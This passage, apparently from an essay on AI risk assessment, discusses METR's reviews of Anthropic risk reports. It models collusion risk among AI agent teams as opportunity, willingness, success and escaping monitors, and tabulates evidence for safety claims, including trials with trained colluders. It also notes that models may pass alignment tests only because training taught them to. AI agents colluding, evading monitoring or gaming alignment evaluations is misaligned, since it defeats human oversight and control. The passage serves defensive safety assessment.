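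In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

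Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion is still a useful model for an operator because it separates agreeing with a rating from agreeing with the reasons for it. METR (2026) did something similar in May. It found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, so METR relied instead on later evidence that the model wasn't capable enough.

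Two teams of agents can have the same risk of collusion today but very different risks once they become more capable. Suppose both teams have an opportunity 50% of the time and a 50% chance of escaping notice. The first team's agents are willing 30% of the time but have a 1% chance of succeeding. The second team's agents are willing 0.6% of the time but have a 50% chance of succeeding. Multiplying the four probabilities gives each team a risk of 0.075%. If a new model raises both teams' chance of succeeding to 100% and changes nothing else, the second team's risk doubles to 0.15%, while the first team's rises a hundredfold to 7.5%.

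Better agents would probably also be harder to catch, which would raise the first team's risk further, even though nobody had weakened a safeguard or made the agents more willing to collude. The original judgement would have been right about the old model but would not apply to the new one.

Such a judgement therefore needs an expiry date and a test hard enough to show the models' limits. The second requirement is getting harder to meet. In October 2025, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. By June 2026, METR (2026) could no longer find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly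 on trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

General capability is only a rough guide to coordination capacity. Some of the agents in *Colosseum* could plan to collude but couldn't turn the plan into matching actions, and a new model might be able to do so without performing much better on software tasks. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation of its assessment. An operator who relies on the agents' inability to collude should repeat the trials with trained colluders for every new model, even if its other scores have barely changed.

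### Claims a developer could defend

The table runs from the easiest evidence to collect to the hardest.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Measured capacity of the known channels | These agents can send at most a stated number of bits through these channels |
| Ordinary runs with and without the limit | This team colluded less often with the limit on this kind of work |
| Trials with trained colluders that had time to adapt | Colluders of this strength rarely succeed against the limit |
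| Estimates of all four factors that allow for common causes | The risk from this model in this role is low for now |
| A limit on damage that works even when collusion succeeds | Collusion by this route can't cost more than a stated amount |

The first kind of evidence supports a claim about harm only if the developer also establishes one of Schroeder de Witt's three conditions. Only the last kind doesn't depend on how clever the agents are or how willing they are to collude, but the agents must be unable to bypass whatever limits the damage. For example, a staged release is little help if the approver can skip the first stage.

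Developers most want to make the fourth claim, and its weakest part is usually the evidence about motive. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A developer could reasonably make the claim "for now" if it also named the events that would end the claim, such as a new model, an extra tool, a larger team or a capability test that no longer finds a limit.

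Outsiders can check the first three claims if the developer publishes its trials. The fourth is harder to check. In Anthropic's case, reviewers saw examples that lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring, but the public version left those examples out.
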